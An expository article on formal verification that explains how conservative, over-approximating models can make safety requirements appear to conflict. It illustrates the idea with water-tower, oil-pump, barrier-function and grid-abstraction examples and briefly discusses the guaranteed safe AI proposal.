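# False conflicts between verified safety requirements caused by conservative models

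## What a verifier checks and what its "no" means

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as its designers require. Chip makers use it routinely, and engineers also apply it to software, aircraft controllers and medical devices. Testing shows how a system behaves in the situations the testers thought to try, whereas a proof covers every situation that a mathematical description of the system allows. A verifier is a program that looks for such a proof.

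A verifier can fail to find a proof because the system is unsafe, or because the model of the system is more pessimistic than the system itself. In the second case, several safety requirements may seem to conflict even though the system could meet all of them.

### Requirements, policies and models

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a water tower used as a test problem in a friendly competition between verification tools. Two pumping stations fill the tower and consumers empty it. The tower must not overflow, it must always hold a reserve for firefighting, and the stations must not extract enough water to exhaust the wells. In the laboratory-sized version, the tank must hold between 28 and 155 litres. Each station can pump at most 0.3 cubic metres an hour and may extract at most 3.6 cubic metres a day, half of what it could pump by running at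 full rate all day.

The limits on the water level and on extraction are requirements, which are conditions on behaviour that a system must always meet, precise enough for a program to check. A joint specification is a set of several requirements that must all hold at once. A policy, which control engineers call a controller, is a rule that fixes what the system does in each situation it can observe. For the tower, it sets the speed of each pump from the water level, the time of day and the amount already extracted. A joint specification is feasible, or "realizable" in automatic program design, if at least one policy meets it.

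The verifier works on a model of the tower, whose core is one line of bookkeeping:

V(next) = V(now) + h × (inflow − demand)

Here V is the volume of water and h is the length of a time step. The engineers know the pumps well, but demand is hard to predict. Abate and colleagues used 88 days of demand readings, taken every 15 minutes at a Danish supplier with 3,700 consumers. A forecast built from the averages still missed actual consumption, most visibly at the peaks, so they treat demand as random and ask for a probabilistic guarantee. A simpler treatment, which makes the logic easier to follow, allows demand to take any value within a set range.

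In *Sciduction*, Seshia (2012) describes a verifier as taking a model of the system, a model of its environment and a requirement, and returning yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a behaviour of the model that breaks the requirement. Seshia warns that this picture is idealised. Engineers mostly write the environment model by hand, which can take months even for a fairly simple microcontroller, and errors in it lead them to miss real faults.

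### Why the model contains too much

Nobody can specify exactly how much water a town will draw from its tower, so the modeller has to over-approximate or under-approximate. An over-approximation contains every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly others. An under-approximation contains only behaviours the real system can show, but possibly not all of them. Under-approximations are useful for finding faults. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) gives the example of bounded model checking, which examines only runs up to a fixed length. Any fault it finds is real, but it can miss faults that appear only in longer runs.

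A proof of safety needs an over-approximation. Write S for the real system, M for the model and φ for the requirement. If every behaviour of S is also a behaviour of M, then

M ⊨ φ ⟹ S ⊨ φ

where ⊨ stands for "satisfies" and ⟹ for "implies". If nothing in the larger collection breaks the requirement, nothing in the smaller one can. *Probabilistic Program Abstractions* (2017) applies the same reasoning to software: list the bad states, such as a program trying to read from an address that does not exist, and show that the model never reaches any of them.

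Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain what the inclusion requires of an abstraction, a smaller model in which each state stands for a set of real states. Every real state must belong to some state of the model, and whenever the real system can move from a point in one set to a point in another, the model must contain a step between the corresponding states. Leaving out a single possible step can void the guarantee, and Peper and colleagues count this among the typical errors of inexperienced modellers.

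If M breaks φ, S may still satisfy it, because the violation may be one of the extra behaviours that S can never show. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) considers a neural network whose output must never exceed some limit c. The verifier replaces it with a simpler network whose output is always at least as high. If c is 10 and the simpler network never goes above 9, the original is safe. If the simpler network gives 12 for some input, the original might give 11 or 4 for that input. If it gives 4, the paper would call this counterexample spurious, because the real network does not break the limit there.

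The tower can produce the same result. Suppose, for illustration, that demand peaks at 350 litres an hour in the morning and evening and totals 6,000 litres a day. A cautious modeller who knows only the peak allows any demand from 0 to 350 litres an hour at any time. This is a correct over-approximation, but it includes a day on which consumers draw 350 litres an hour for 24 hours, or 8,400 litres. On that day the two stations may extract only 7,200 litres between them and the tank can supply at most 127 more, so no policy preserves the firefighting reserve. The verifier therefore reports that no policy meets all the requirements.

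Yet the real tower has an easy solution. If the pumps replace every 15 minutes what consumers drew in the previous 15 minutes, the level stays within a band of about 88 litres and the stations extract about 6,000 litres a day. A result like this, where no policy meets all the requirements in the model but one does in the real system, is called spurious infeasibility.

### Soundness and completeness

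A method is sound if a "safe" result is always true of the real system, provided the method's assumptions hold. It is complete if it finds a safe policy whenever one exists or, when checking a given policy, can prove every requirement that the policy meets.

Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. *FAME* (2026), which deals with neural networks, describes a common technique called abstract interpretation, which passes whole ranges of values through a network at once and keeps bounds on the results. The method is sound because the bounds always enclose the true values. It is incomplete because the bounds may be too loose to prove a property that holds, in which case the verifier returns "don't know". *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) calls this outcome "inconclusive". A "no" from such a verifier means only that it did not prove the property, so it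 doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

Exact solvers, which *FAME* classes as complete, are exact only about the model they receive. Given the cautious model of the tower, an exact solver would correctly report that no policy works for that model, even though one works for the real tower. Rounding is a smaller hazard that affects both "yes" and "no" answers. Most leading solvers for linear constraints calculate with rounded numbers, and *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* points out that they may declare a solvable set of constraints unsolvable, or the reverse.

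*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies on verifying the plans of language-model agents and found no approach that was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the task and light enough to leave the agent useful.

### Checking a policy and searching for one

Of the tools in the ARCH competition, nine mainly calculate how likely a system is to reach a given set of states, and eight search for a policy that keeps it safe. If a verifier checks one policy and fails to prove it safe, its "no" applies only to that policy, and the operator can try another. A tool that searches all the policies and finds none gives a "no" that applies to the joint specification, so only a search can report that requirements conflict.

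For the tower, write φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ for the limits on overflow, reserve and extraction, and M(π) for the model running under policy π. The one-way logic carries over to a search:

M(π) ⊨ φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ φ₃ ⟹ S(π) ⊨ φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ φ₃

where ∧ means "and". A policy that works in the model works in the real system. If no π works in the model, one may still work in the real system.

Searching is also harder than checking, as Seshia illustrates with circuit design. Checking whether two simple circuits always give the same output is hard in theory, but industry does it routinely. Theorists believe that building such a circuit from a fixed set of parts is harder still, and in 2012 it was possible only in very limited settings.

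Computer scientists usually describe the search as a game. The idea goes back to the logician Alonzo Church, who in 1957 posed the problem of constructing a program from its specification or showing that no such program exists. *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) describes a game with infinitely many rounds. In each round, the environment produces an input and the program must answer with an output. A winning strategy is a program that meets the specification whatever inputs arrive. In *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (2016), the game takes place on a graph whose points are the states of the system and its environment and whose arrows are their possible actions. The controller is player 1, and the environment is player 2, whose goal is to prevent player 1 from meeting the specification.

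Treating the tower's consumers as a hostile opponent is a convenient way to cover every case, since a policy that withstands the worst permitted demand also withstands milder ones. *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks* (2022) designs robot behaviour in this way, with the environment moving first and the robot responding. Under its definition, the robot also wins if it can make the environment break the designers' assumptions about it, so even a "yes" is worth checking.

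In the game, an over-approximation is a model that gives the environment extra moves, but it must not give the policy any. If the model included a third pumping station that the town does not own, the verifier would approve policies that the town cannot carry out, and it would no longer be sound. Because the extra moves can only count against the policy, the verifier may give a false "no" but never a false "yes".

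An industrial case has the same structure with tighter numbers. Zhao, Zhan and colleagues (2012), in *A "Hybrid" Approach for Synthesizing Optimal Controllers of Hybrid Systems*, studied an oil pump from the German company HYDAC. A machine draws oil from a tank in a 20-second cycle while a pump refills the tank at 2.2 litres a second. The volume must stay between 4.9 and 25.1 litres, and at least two seconds must pass between pump switches. The environment's moves are the errors the engineers allow for: consumption may vary by up to 0.1 litres a second, the volume reading by 0.06 litres and the clock by 0.015 seconds. The machine normally draws 14.2 litres in a cycle, but with the permitted variation it can draw anywhere from 13.2 to 15.2.

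Zhao and colleagues looked for a range of starting volumes where, from any volume in the range, some switching schedule would keep the oil within its limits for 20 seconds and then return the volume to the range, whatever errors occurred. The pump could then repeat the cycle forever. They chose schedules that kept the average volume of oil low, to reduce energy use and wear. The result was up to 7.5 per cent better than that of Kim Larsen and colleagues, who had solved the problem as a game. Larsen's team had divided time into discrete steps, which could have produced an incorrect controller, so they checked the result with a separate tool. Searching in a rough model and checking in a better one is a common way to guard against this problem.

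### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose applying this approach to AI systems in general. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss serious failures and the system will meet situations unlike the tests. Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

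In the formal version, a policy takes the history of observations and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. The world model takes a state and an action and gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next, so it can represent both chance and ignorance. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier calculates or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. A guarantee may therefore be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a simple "yes".

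Any such guarantee is only as good as the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 100, that is about 90 per cent. They worry less about the difficulty of finding proofs, which they would leave largely to AI, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof however hard it was to find.

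The idea has influenced research policy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its priorities. The British research agency ARIA funds a programme, Safeguarded AI, which at first aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In May 2026 its director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million into tools that AI agents can use to produce verified software and designs, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

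The definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a world model that covers all future effects relevant to the specification, with these "conservatively overapproximated" where feasible. People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier confirm that the specification holds for every combination. A set wide enough to include everything people might do will also include things no one would do. A policy could meet every requirement among actual people, including any bound on harm, and fail only when people in the model do things no real person would. The verifier would then report a conflict between requirements that exists only in the world model.

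## Real conflicts and apparent conflicts between requirements

When requirements really conflict, the designers have to drop a requirement, change the machine, or abandon the project. If the conflict exists only in the model, as it did for the water tower, they can keep every requirement and refine the model.

### Definitions

Write Φ for the joint specification, S(π) for the real system running under policy π, and V(π) for the verifier's model running under it.

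Genuine infeasibility means that S(π) ⊨ Φ holds for no policy π.

Spurious infeasibility means that V(π) ⊨ Φ holds for no policy π, although S(π) ⊨ Φ holds for at least one.

Computer scientists who synthesise programs use the word "unrealisable" for both real and apparent conflicts. *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (2021) calls a specification unrealisable when the environment can defeat every strategy the system might adopt. This definition applies to the game between system and environment as the designers wrote it down, so a tool can be right to call a specification unrealisable even though the real system could meet it.

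Designers rarely know S exactly, so V has to cover an uncertainty set, which contains every candidate model they cannot rule out. If the real system is in the set, each claim in this table implies the one below it.

| Claim | What it states |
|---|---|
| Provable | One policy meets Φ in the verifier's model |
| Robustly feasible | One policy meets Φ in every candidate model |
| Separately feasible | Every candidate model has a policy that meets Φ, perhaps a different one for each |
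| Feasible | Some policy meets Φ in the real system |

A weaker claim can hold when a stronger one fails, and spurious conflicts arise in these cases. If a specification is robustly feasible but not provable, the verifier's method has created the conflict. If it is separately feasible but not robustly feasible, the conflict comes from the designers' ignorance, because they could name a safe policy if they knew which candidate was true. Ignorance also causes the conflict when one candidate has no safe policy but the real system is a different candidate.

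*Policies Grow on Trees* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot whose requirements conflict or not depending on where a chair stands. The robot must carry coffee across a slippery floor to a desk, succeed 99 per cent of the time, and avoid the chair. If the chair is in the upper left of the room, the robot goes round by the bottom right corner. If the chair is on the right, it follows the left wall. If the chair is near the entrance, no policy reaches 99 per cent, so the conflict is real. The robot scans the room as it enters and can choose its route accordingly. A robot that could not see the chair would need a single route that worked for every chair position, and there might be none.

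### Conflicts that the method creates

Checking millions of rooms one at a time is slow, so Andriushchenko and colleagues check them together in a game. The robot picks a move, and an opponent then picks the room where the move happens. The opponent may pick a different room at every step, so it can in effect put the chair in the way after the robot has chosen its route, which can't happen in any actual room.

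If the robot wins, one policy works in every room. If it loses, the result is usually inconclusive, and the algorithm splits the rooms into smaller groups and tries again. The exception is when the opponent kept to a single room throughout, which proves that no policy works in that room.

In a smaller example from the same paper, with a family of two models, the game guarantees a 60 per cent chance of reaching the target. An optimistic calculation, which lets the policy choose the model as well as the move, gives 80 per cent. No policy can therefore meet a requirement of 90 per cent in either model, but a single policy can meet a requirement of 50 per cent in both. The two figures don't settle whether a requirement of 70 per cent can be met.

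Sometimes the extra behaviour is arithmetically impossible. *Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories Using Abstraction Refinement* (2021) describes a program that adjusts a number x while the environment supplies other numbers. The tool turns conditions such as "x is at least 0" and "x is below 10" into separate true-or-false labels and drops the arithmetic that connects them. In the resulting model, the environment can make x both below 0 and at least 10. Later it can subtract 1 from a number below 10 and get at least 10. The tool reported the task unrealizable five times, adding some of the missing arithmetic each time, before it found a program that worked. For the same reason, *Abstractions and sensor design in partial-information, reactive controller synthesis* (2014) treats a winning strategy for the environment in a simplified game as a counterexample that still needs checking.

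A loose bound can also create a false conflict, even when no states are grouped together. *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares, 2026) studies controllers that learn from data how to keep a nonlinear system inside a given region. Many existing methods treat the nonlinear part as a disturbance and bound it by a single worst-case value for the whole region. The paper's method instead calculates how the nonlinear part bends each boundary of the region. Starting from the same region, this method tolerated nonlinearities up to 188 times larger than the single-bound method did, and it certified safe sets up to 4.1 times larger. For systems with nonlinearities between the two methods' limits, the single-bound method would find no certificate even though a safe controller exists.

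### Conflicts that come from ignorance

Better calculation cannot supply a missing fact about the world. *Ifs and Oughts* (2010), a paper in moral philosophy, opens with ten miners trapped together in one of two shafts as flood water rises. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft but do not know which one holds the miners. If they block the miners' shaft, all ten live, and if they block the other, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water divides and one miner drowns.

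Suppose the requirement is that all ten miners survive. Whichever shaft they are in, some action meets the requirement, but no single action meets it in both cases. The paper takes it as obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft, which saves nine miners but is certain to break the requirement.

A policy that acts over time can sometimes escape a conflict between requirements by learning which environment it is in. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) describes a game with a deck that holds two cards of one type and one of another. The player may draw as often as she likes, with the same odds each time, and must then guess which type has two cards. Each deck has a guess that is certain to win, but no strategy is certain to win against both, because either deck can produce any sequence of draws. If she guesses the type she has drawn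 more often, she is right about 74 per cent of the time after three draws and 88 per cent after eleven, and with enough draws she can get as close to 100 per cent as she wants.

The player can meet a requirement to win with 99 per cent probability, but not one to win without fail. In one version of the game, each request for a card carries some risk that she must guess at once, which keeps her chance of winning below a fixed limit of less than 100 per cent, however patient she is.

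Bordais and Raskin prove that designers gain nothing by assigning probabilities to the candidates when success must have probability 1. If every candidate has some chance of being true, a strategy that succeeds with probability 1 averaged over the candidates must succeed with probability 1 in each of them.

Not knowing which model applies also makes the search for a policy harder. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that finding a good policy for each candidate model separately takes time polynomial in the size of the problem. Deciding whether a single policy works for all of them is NP-complete, even for policies that look only at the current state, so no known method is fast in every case. They give an example of three models that each have a winning policy of this simple type, though no single one wins in all three. Policies with memory can do better in general, because they can use past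 events to infer which model they are in.

Checking whether the requirements still conflict under full information takes little computation and shows whether limited information is the cause. Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2016) point out in *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* that a player who cannot reach a goal with full information cannot reach it with less. If the conflict remains under full information, better sensors will not resolve it.

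### Is a conflict from ignorance really spurious?

The miners case fits the definition of an apparent conflict. Some action would save all ten miners, so "no action saves all ten" is false as a statement about the mine. Calling the conflict apparent is also useful, because designers then know that information could remove it. A microphone lowered into one shaft might be enough. If they thought the conflict was real, they might weaken the requirement instead of taking a measurement.

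The argument against calling such a conflict merely apparent is that the verifier has made no mistake. Any of the candidate models could be the true one, and whichever policy the designers pick would be unsafe in at least one of them. The claim that a safe policy exists is also weak. Someone who has one attempt at a lock and doesn't know the combination has a policy that opens it, which is to dial the right number. By that standard, hardly any guessing problem is infeasible.

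Logicians who study games with hidden information distinguish the two senses. Jamroga and colleagues use one operator for what players can "identify and execute" and another for what they might achieve with lucky guesses. They adopt the "subjective" reading, which requires a strategy to succeed from every state the players consider possible. In bridge, their example, a good plan must win against every hand the opponents might hold. The "objective" reading requires success only from the actual state. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) makes a finer distinction between knowing that some strategy works and knowing which one works. The rescuers at the mine know that some strategy works but not which one.

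The objection is right for anyone deciding whether to switch a system on. They need a policy they can justify, and until they learn more, a conflict caused by ignorance constrains them as much as a real one. It is still worth calling such a conflict spurious, because they should try to resolve it by learning more before they give up a requirement. Calling it spurious doesn't justify choosing a policy and hoping it meets every requirement.

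### Barrier functions and the two-stage test

Control engineers have drawn a similar line for systems whose equations they know exactly. It concerns the control barrier function, a common way to prove that a machine stays safe. The function gives every state a score h, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The controller may do as it likes as long as the score does not fall too fast:

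h′ ≥ −α(h)

Here h′ is the rate at which the score changes, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and rises with h. The score can fall quickly far from the edge of the safe set, but it cannot fall at all at the edge. If every state has a permitted input that satisfies the inequality, h is a valid barrier function, and any reasonably smooth controller that obeys the inequality keeps the system in the safe set forever.

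Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, complains that roboticists often skip the check and rely on a candidate score. But he also notes that a route planner that discards every movement failing the inequality may report "no solution" when a collision-free path exists.

*On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why the inequality may have no solution in some state. The infeasibility is intrinsic if, at some point on the edge of the safe set, no permitted input can stop the system from leaving. It is representational if, at every point on the edge, some permitted input can keep the system in the set, but the chosen h and α require more than the actuators can deliver somewhere inside.

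To tell a real conflict from an apparent one, the engineer first tests the edge of the safe set. This test does not depend on the choice of score h. If it fails, no h or α will help, and the engineer has to change the safe set or the machine. If it succeeds but the inequality still has no solution somewhere, a different h or α may be enough.

Their example has one variable, x, and an input u:

x′ = νx(1 − x²) + xu, with u between −ν/4 and ν/4

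The constant ν is positive and sets the speed, and the safe set is every x from −1 to 1. With u = 0, the state drifts outwards from the centre, slows as it approaches 1 or −1, and never crosses either. No control is therefore needed to keep the state in the safe set, and the edge test succeeds.

Now take the score h = 1 − x². Its rate of change is −2x·x′, which works out as −2(1 − h)(νh + u). The input that does most to hold the score up is u = −ν/4. With α(h) = κh, where κ is a number that the engineer chooses, the inequality has a solution exactly where

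−2ν(1 − h)(h − ¼) + κh ≥ 0

If κ = ν/2, the left side simplifies to 2ν(h − ½)². A square is never negative, so the controller can always meet the constraint, with zero margin at h = ½.

If κ = ν/4, the left side becomes ν(2h² − 2.25h + 0.5), which is negative for h between about 0.305 and 0.820. These values correspond to x between about 0.42 and 0.83 on either side of the centre. No control input satisfies the rule in this zone. At h = ½, for example, the score falls at a rate of at least 0.25ν whatever the controller does, but the rule allows only 0.125ν. The system is in no danger, though. If it starts at x = 0.5 and the controller pushes inwards as hard as it can, the system drifts out through the zone and comes to rest at about x = 0.87, which is still inside the safe set.

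Changing either κ or the score can remove the problem. Raising κ from ν/4 to ν/2 is enough for the score 1 − x². At κ = 3ν/8, that score still fails, but 1 − x⁴, which describes the same safe set, succeeds.

A steeper α can only relax the rule in this system, because the input acts directly on the speed. Kim warns that in machines with inertia it can have the opposite effect, because it permits a fast approach and then requires more braking than the motors can supply.

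For their intrinsic case, Lin and colleagues use a vehicle with limited braking that moves between two walls. The proposed safe set contains every position between the walls at any speed. Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/2u, where u is the vehicle's strongest braking. At 2 metres per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, that is 2 metres, so if the wall is 1 metre away no policy can prevent a collision. In simulation, the vehicle left the set under a single barrier rule, under a switch to a steeper rule when the constraint first became impossible to satisfy, and under full braking from the start. They repaired the set by removing every state from which the vehicle could not stop in time.

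Intrinsic infeasibility applies to a whole set of states, so it is slightly broader than genuine infeasibility. For example, a vehicle that starts slowly in the middle of the room can stay safe forever, so a specification that requires such a start is feasible even though the set fails the edge test.

A controller that doesn't look far enough ahead may also steer into a conflict it could have avoided. In an example from Modares and colleagues, an object at position 0.5 with speed 0.4 must stay within 1 of the origin. A controller that looks one step ahead and uses as little effort as possible does nothing, so the object moves to 0.9 and can then no longer avoid reaching 1.3. Braking at once would have stopped it at 0.9, so the conflict is real only from the second step on. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly reports infeasibility that disappears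 when the controller looks far enough ahead.

Lin and colleagues also measure how severe an intrinsic conflict is. Their "invariance authority demand" is the actuator strength needed to hold the system at the worst point on the edge of the safe set, divided by the strength available. If the value is 1 or less, the system can be kept inside the set. For the system x′ = 1.4x + 0.6u, with u and x both required to stay between −1 and 1, the value is about 2.3. Keeping this system safe requires either actuators about 2.3 times as strong or a safe set that extends only to ±0.43. In the earlier example the value is zero because the state never crosses the edge by itself.

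Lin and colleagues concede that telling the two causes apart may take as much computation as verifying a barrier function. They also use exact equations, so their two-stage test does not cover conflicts that come from ignorance. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists feasibility under strict barrier rules among the field's open problems, along with satisfying safety and stability conditions together when the model is uncertain.

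### When the answer is "unknown"

A solver may also stop without an answer because it ran out of time or memory, or because its bounds were too loose to decide. This "unknown" result leaves open whether a safe policy exists, even in the model, and extra time alone may turn it into a "yes" or a "no". A spurious "no" means that no safe policy exists in the model, so running the same search for longer will not change it.

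When a tool reports only that verification failed, it is easy to mistake an apparent conflict for a real one. In one benchmark of 94 million models used by Andriushchenko and colleagues, solving the models one by one covered 3.7 per cent in 24 hours and left the rest undecided. Their own algorithm finished in under 30 minutes and found 246 policies that together served every model for which a winning policy existed. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a trained policy seemed unable to satisfy its constraint after 50 training steps, but the problem largely vanished after 10,000. More time does not always help. Bordais and Raskin explain that most questions about whether a policy can succeed for certain are undecidable when the policy cannot fully observe the state of the system, so no algorithm answers them correctly in every case.

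Besset, Tillet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Constraint Extraction for Corrective Control under STL Specifications*, use a verifier that gives one of three verdicts. They study a vehicle that must visit two waypoints within set times, avoid two obstacles and settle in a goal area. The verifier computes a tube that encloses every path the vehicle might take. The verdict is "satisfied" if the whole tube satisfies the specification, "violated" if the whole tube violates it, and "indeterminate" if the tube crosses a boundary. In the last case, the vehicle may be able to take the paths that cross, or they may be in the tube only because it is an overestimate.

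When part of the tube lies outside the limits, the system uses a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, to find the smallest steering correction that brings the entire tube inside them. It first shrinks each permitted region by a margin for uncertainty, approximation and rounding errors. If the margin is wider than the region, no permitted region remains and the program is infeasible, even if the vehicle could actually stay within the limits.

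Besset and colleagues warn that an infeasible program "does not necessarily imply infeasibility of the original problem". They name two other possible causes, the error margin and tight limits on the size of the corrections. Relaxing the limits increases the margin, so fixing one cause can worsen the other. Their method relaxes the limits, recomputes the tube and tries again, but it is not guaranteed to converge. If it still fails after a fixed number of attempts, the vehicle either plans a new route or makes a safe stop.

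## How grouping states together creates apparent conflicts

A verifier searching for a policy has to consider every state the system might be in, and most systems have too many. Each additional feature multiplies the number of states, and a continuous variable such as position or speed has infinitely many values. Verifiers therefore usually search an abstraction, a simplified model that treats groups of real states as one. To stay sound, the abstraction must assume the worst about each group, so requirements that the real system could easily meet together may look incompatible.

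### Building the abstract game

*Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) describes the construction for games between a policy and its environment. The policy chooses the next step at some states, the environment chooses it at others, and at the rest the next step is random, with fixed probabilities. Each state has a reward, and the policy tries to keep its average reward above a given value whatever the environment does.

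To build the smaller game, the modeller sorts the states into groups, never mixing states where the policy moves with states where the environment moves. Chance states stay ungrouped. The modeller then decides which steps exist between any two groups A and B:

- The policy may step from A to B if every real state in A has a step to some state in B.
- The environment may step from A to B if at least one real state in A has a step to some state in B.

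A group's reward is the lowest reward of any state in it.

Suppose all of a robot's positions in a room form one group, and the robot can step into the corridor only from beside the door. The first rule removes the policy's step from "room" to "corridor", because a robot in the middle of the room cannot take it. Now suppose a forklift can hit the robot only beside the door. Because the group includes those positions, under the second rule the forklift can hit the robot anywhere in the room.

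Grouping states together gives the policy fewer moves than it has in reality and the environment more. Chatterjee and colleagues show that any policy found by searching the abstract game also works in the real one, but that the search can miss policies that exist. In their example, a game with eleven states, the policy can secure an average reward of 0.7. In the abstract version, the environment can hold the average down to 0.15 by always taking the same step out of one group of states. A required average of 0.5 can therefore be met in the real game but not in the abstract one.

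### A tank with two requirements

The same construction can make two requirements appear to conflict. Suppose a tank's level is a whole number from 0 to 9, where 0 is dry, 9 is overflow, and levels 1 to 8 are allowed. At each step the policy must either fill the tank by one unit or drain it by one. Draining at level 0 or filling at level 9 leaves the level unchanged. The requirements are that the tank never runs dry and never overflows.

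With the exact levels, filling at levels 1 to 4 and draining at levels 5 to 8 is a safe policy. From any allowed level, the tank moves towards the middle and then alternates between 4 and 5.

Now put all the allowed levels into one group. The policy chooses an action, and the environment then chooses among the groups where that action could lead. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, define the possible outcomes this way: action a leads from group C to group C′ if at least one real state in C can land in C′ under a. For the tank, this gives:

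| Action in the allowed group | What happens in the real tank | What the environment may choose in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fill | Levels 1–7 rise to 2–8, and level 8 rises to 9 | Allowed or overflow |
| Drain | Levels 2–8 fall to 1–7, and level 1 falls to 0 | Allowed or dry |

If the policy fills, the environment can choose overflow, and if it drains, the environment can choose dry. Either violation can happen at the first step, so memory and randomization don't help. The verifier correctly reports that no policy in the model meets both requirements.

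Each requirement alone is easy to meet, even in the model. A policy that always fills never lets the tank run dry, because filling leads only to the allowed levels or to overflow, and a full tank stays full. A policy that always drains never lets it overflow. An engineer who tests the requirements separately and then together would see the same pattern as in a real conflict, where each can be met alone but not both at once.

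The real tank cannot behave as the environment does here, because after one drain its level is at most 7, so the next fill cannot make it overflow. The model records only that the level is allowed, so it permits an overflow after any number of drains. Splitting the allowed levels into 1–4 and 5–8 is enough to remove the conflict.

*Abstractions and sensor design in partial-information, reactive controller synthesis* contains a similar case. A robot at position 4, between walls at −1 and 9, moves exactly 2 units left, to position 2. The first version of the model records only that the robot is somewhere between the walls, so it allows the environment to put the robot into the left-hand wall after this move.

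### Grids

For systems that vary continuously, engineers usually divide the range of states into a grid of rectangular cells, and each cell becomes one state of the model. Brorholt and colleagues use such grids to compute a shield, which lists the safe actions in each cell and blocks the others while a learning program looks for an efficient policy. The method first marks every cell that contains an unsafe state. It then marks any cell where every available action might lead to a marked cell, and repeats this until nothing changes. The cells left unmarked form the largest set with this property:

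C is safe if all of C meets the requirement and some action leads from C only to safe cells.

In the tank, the first round marks dry and overflow and the second marks the allowed group, which leaves nothing.

In one example from Brorholt and colleagues, a point circles the centre of a square area with a disc-shaped obstacle in the middle. The point keeps the same distance from the centre, so it is safe from any start outside the obstacle. They divide the area into 16 square cells. The method first marks as unsafe the cells that touch the obstacle. It then marks any cell containing a point that would next land in a marked cell, and repeating this step eventually marks all 16. If each cell instead covers a range of angles and a range of distances from the centre, the marks never spread, because circling does not change the distance.

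Using smaller cells does not always remove apparent conflicts. In a version with several obstacles, where a satellite can also move inwards or outwards, a grid of 176,400 square cells still marked a large area around the central obstacle as unsafe, although flying straight ahead was safe there. A grid of 27,300 cells based on angle and distance fitted the obstacle tightly.

The results for a bouncing ball depended heavily on which states shared a cell. In this example, a player must keep the ball bouncing and can hit it only when it is at least four metres up. With cells based on height and velocity, the grid had to be very fine to leave any cell unmarked, and Brorholt and colleagues used one with 520,000 cells. With cells based on energy and velocity, 650 were enough, because a ball in free flight keeps its energy. With cells based on energy and height, the method marked every cell, because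 the model could not distinguish a rising ball from a falling one with the same energy and height.

Brorholt and colleagues determine where each cell leads by simulating a sample of its states. Every step found this way is possible, though some possible steps may be missed. A full over-approximation of the same grids would therefore mark at least as many cells unsafe, so the cases where no safe cell remained would still have none.

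A grid covers only a limited range of states, so the tool also has to handle the states outside it. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) puts all of them into one extra cell that the system never leaves. In one setting, the tool samples states outside the grid to decide whether this cell is safe. For the ball, the sample included a state in which the ball counted as stopped despite being at height 22 with velocity 26. The ball may never be able to reach this state, but the tool treated the whole outside as unsafe because of it, and the resulting shield forbids the player to hit a fast ball. The shield is more permissive when the user declares the outside safe.

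Even when a method that uses a coarse grid finds a controller, that controller may work from fewer starting states than the best possible one, according to *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025).

### Boxes around curved shapes

To decide where a cell leads, the modeller needs to know where its states will be one step later. A nonlinear system may stretch, shear or fold the cell into a shape that is hard to describe. As Peper and colleagues explain, a common shortcut is to draw the smallest upright box around that shape and add a transition to every cell the box touches.

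The states a system can reach in one step might form a narrow strip running diagonally across a block of 10 by 10 cells. The strip touches 28 cells, but the box around it touches all 100. A model that uses the box therefore contains 72 steps that the system can never take, called spurious transitions. If an obstacle lies in any of those 72 cells, the environment in the model can move the system into it, so the policy has to avoid a harmless action.

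Peper and colleagues measured the effect on a standard test problem in which a small car must climb out of a valley. A single cell had steps to as many as 80 others with boxes, 51 with slanted shapes that fit more closely, and 10 when they sampled states and recorded only the steps they saw. Sampling may have missed a few real steps, but most of the 80 were probably spurious. Boxes fit fairly closely when the motion is linear, so the problem does not arise in every system.

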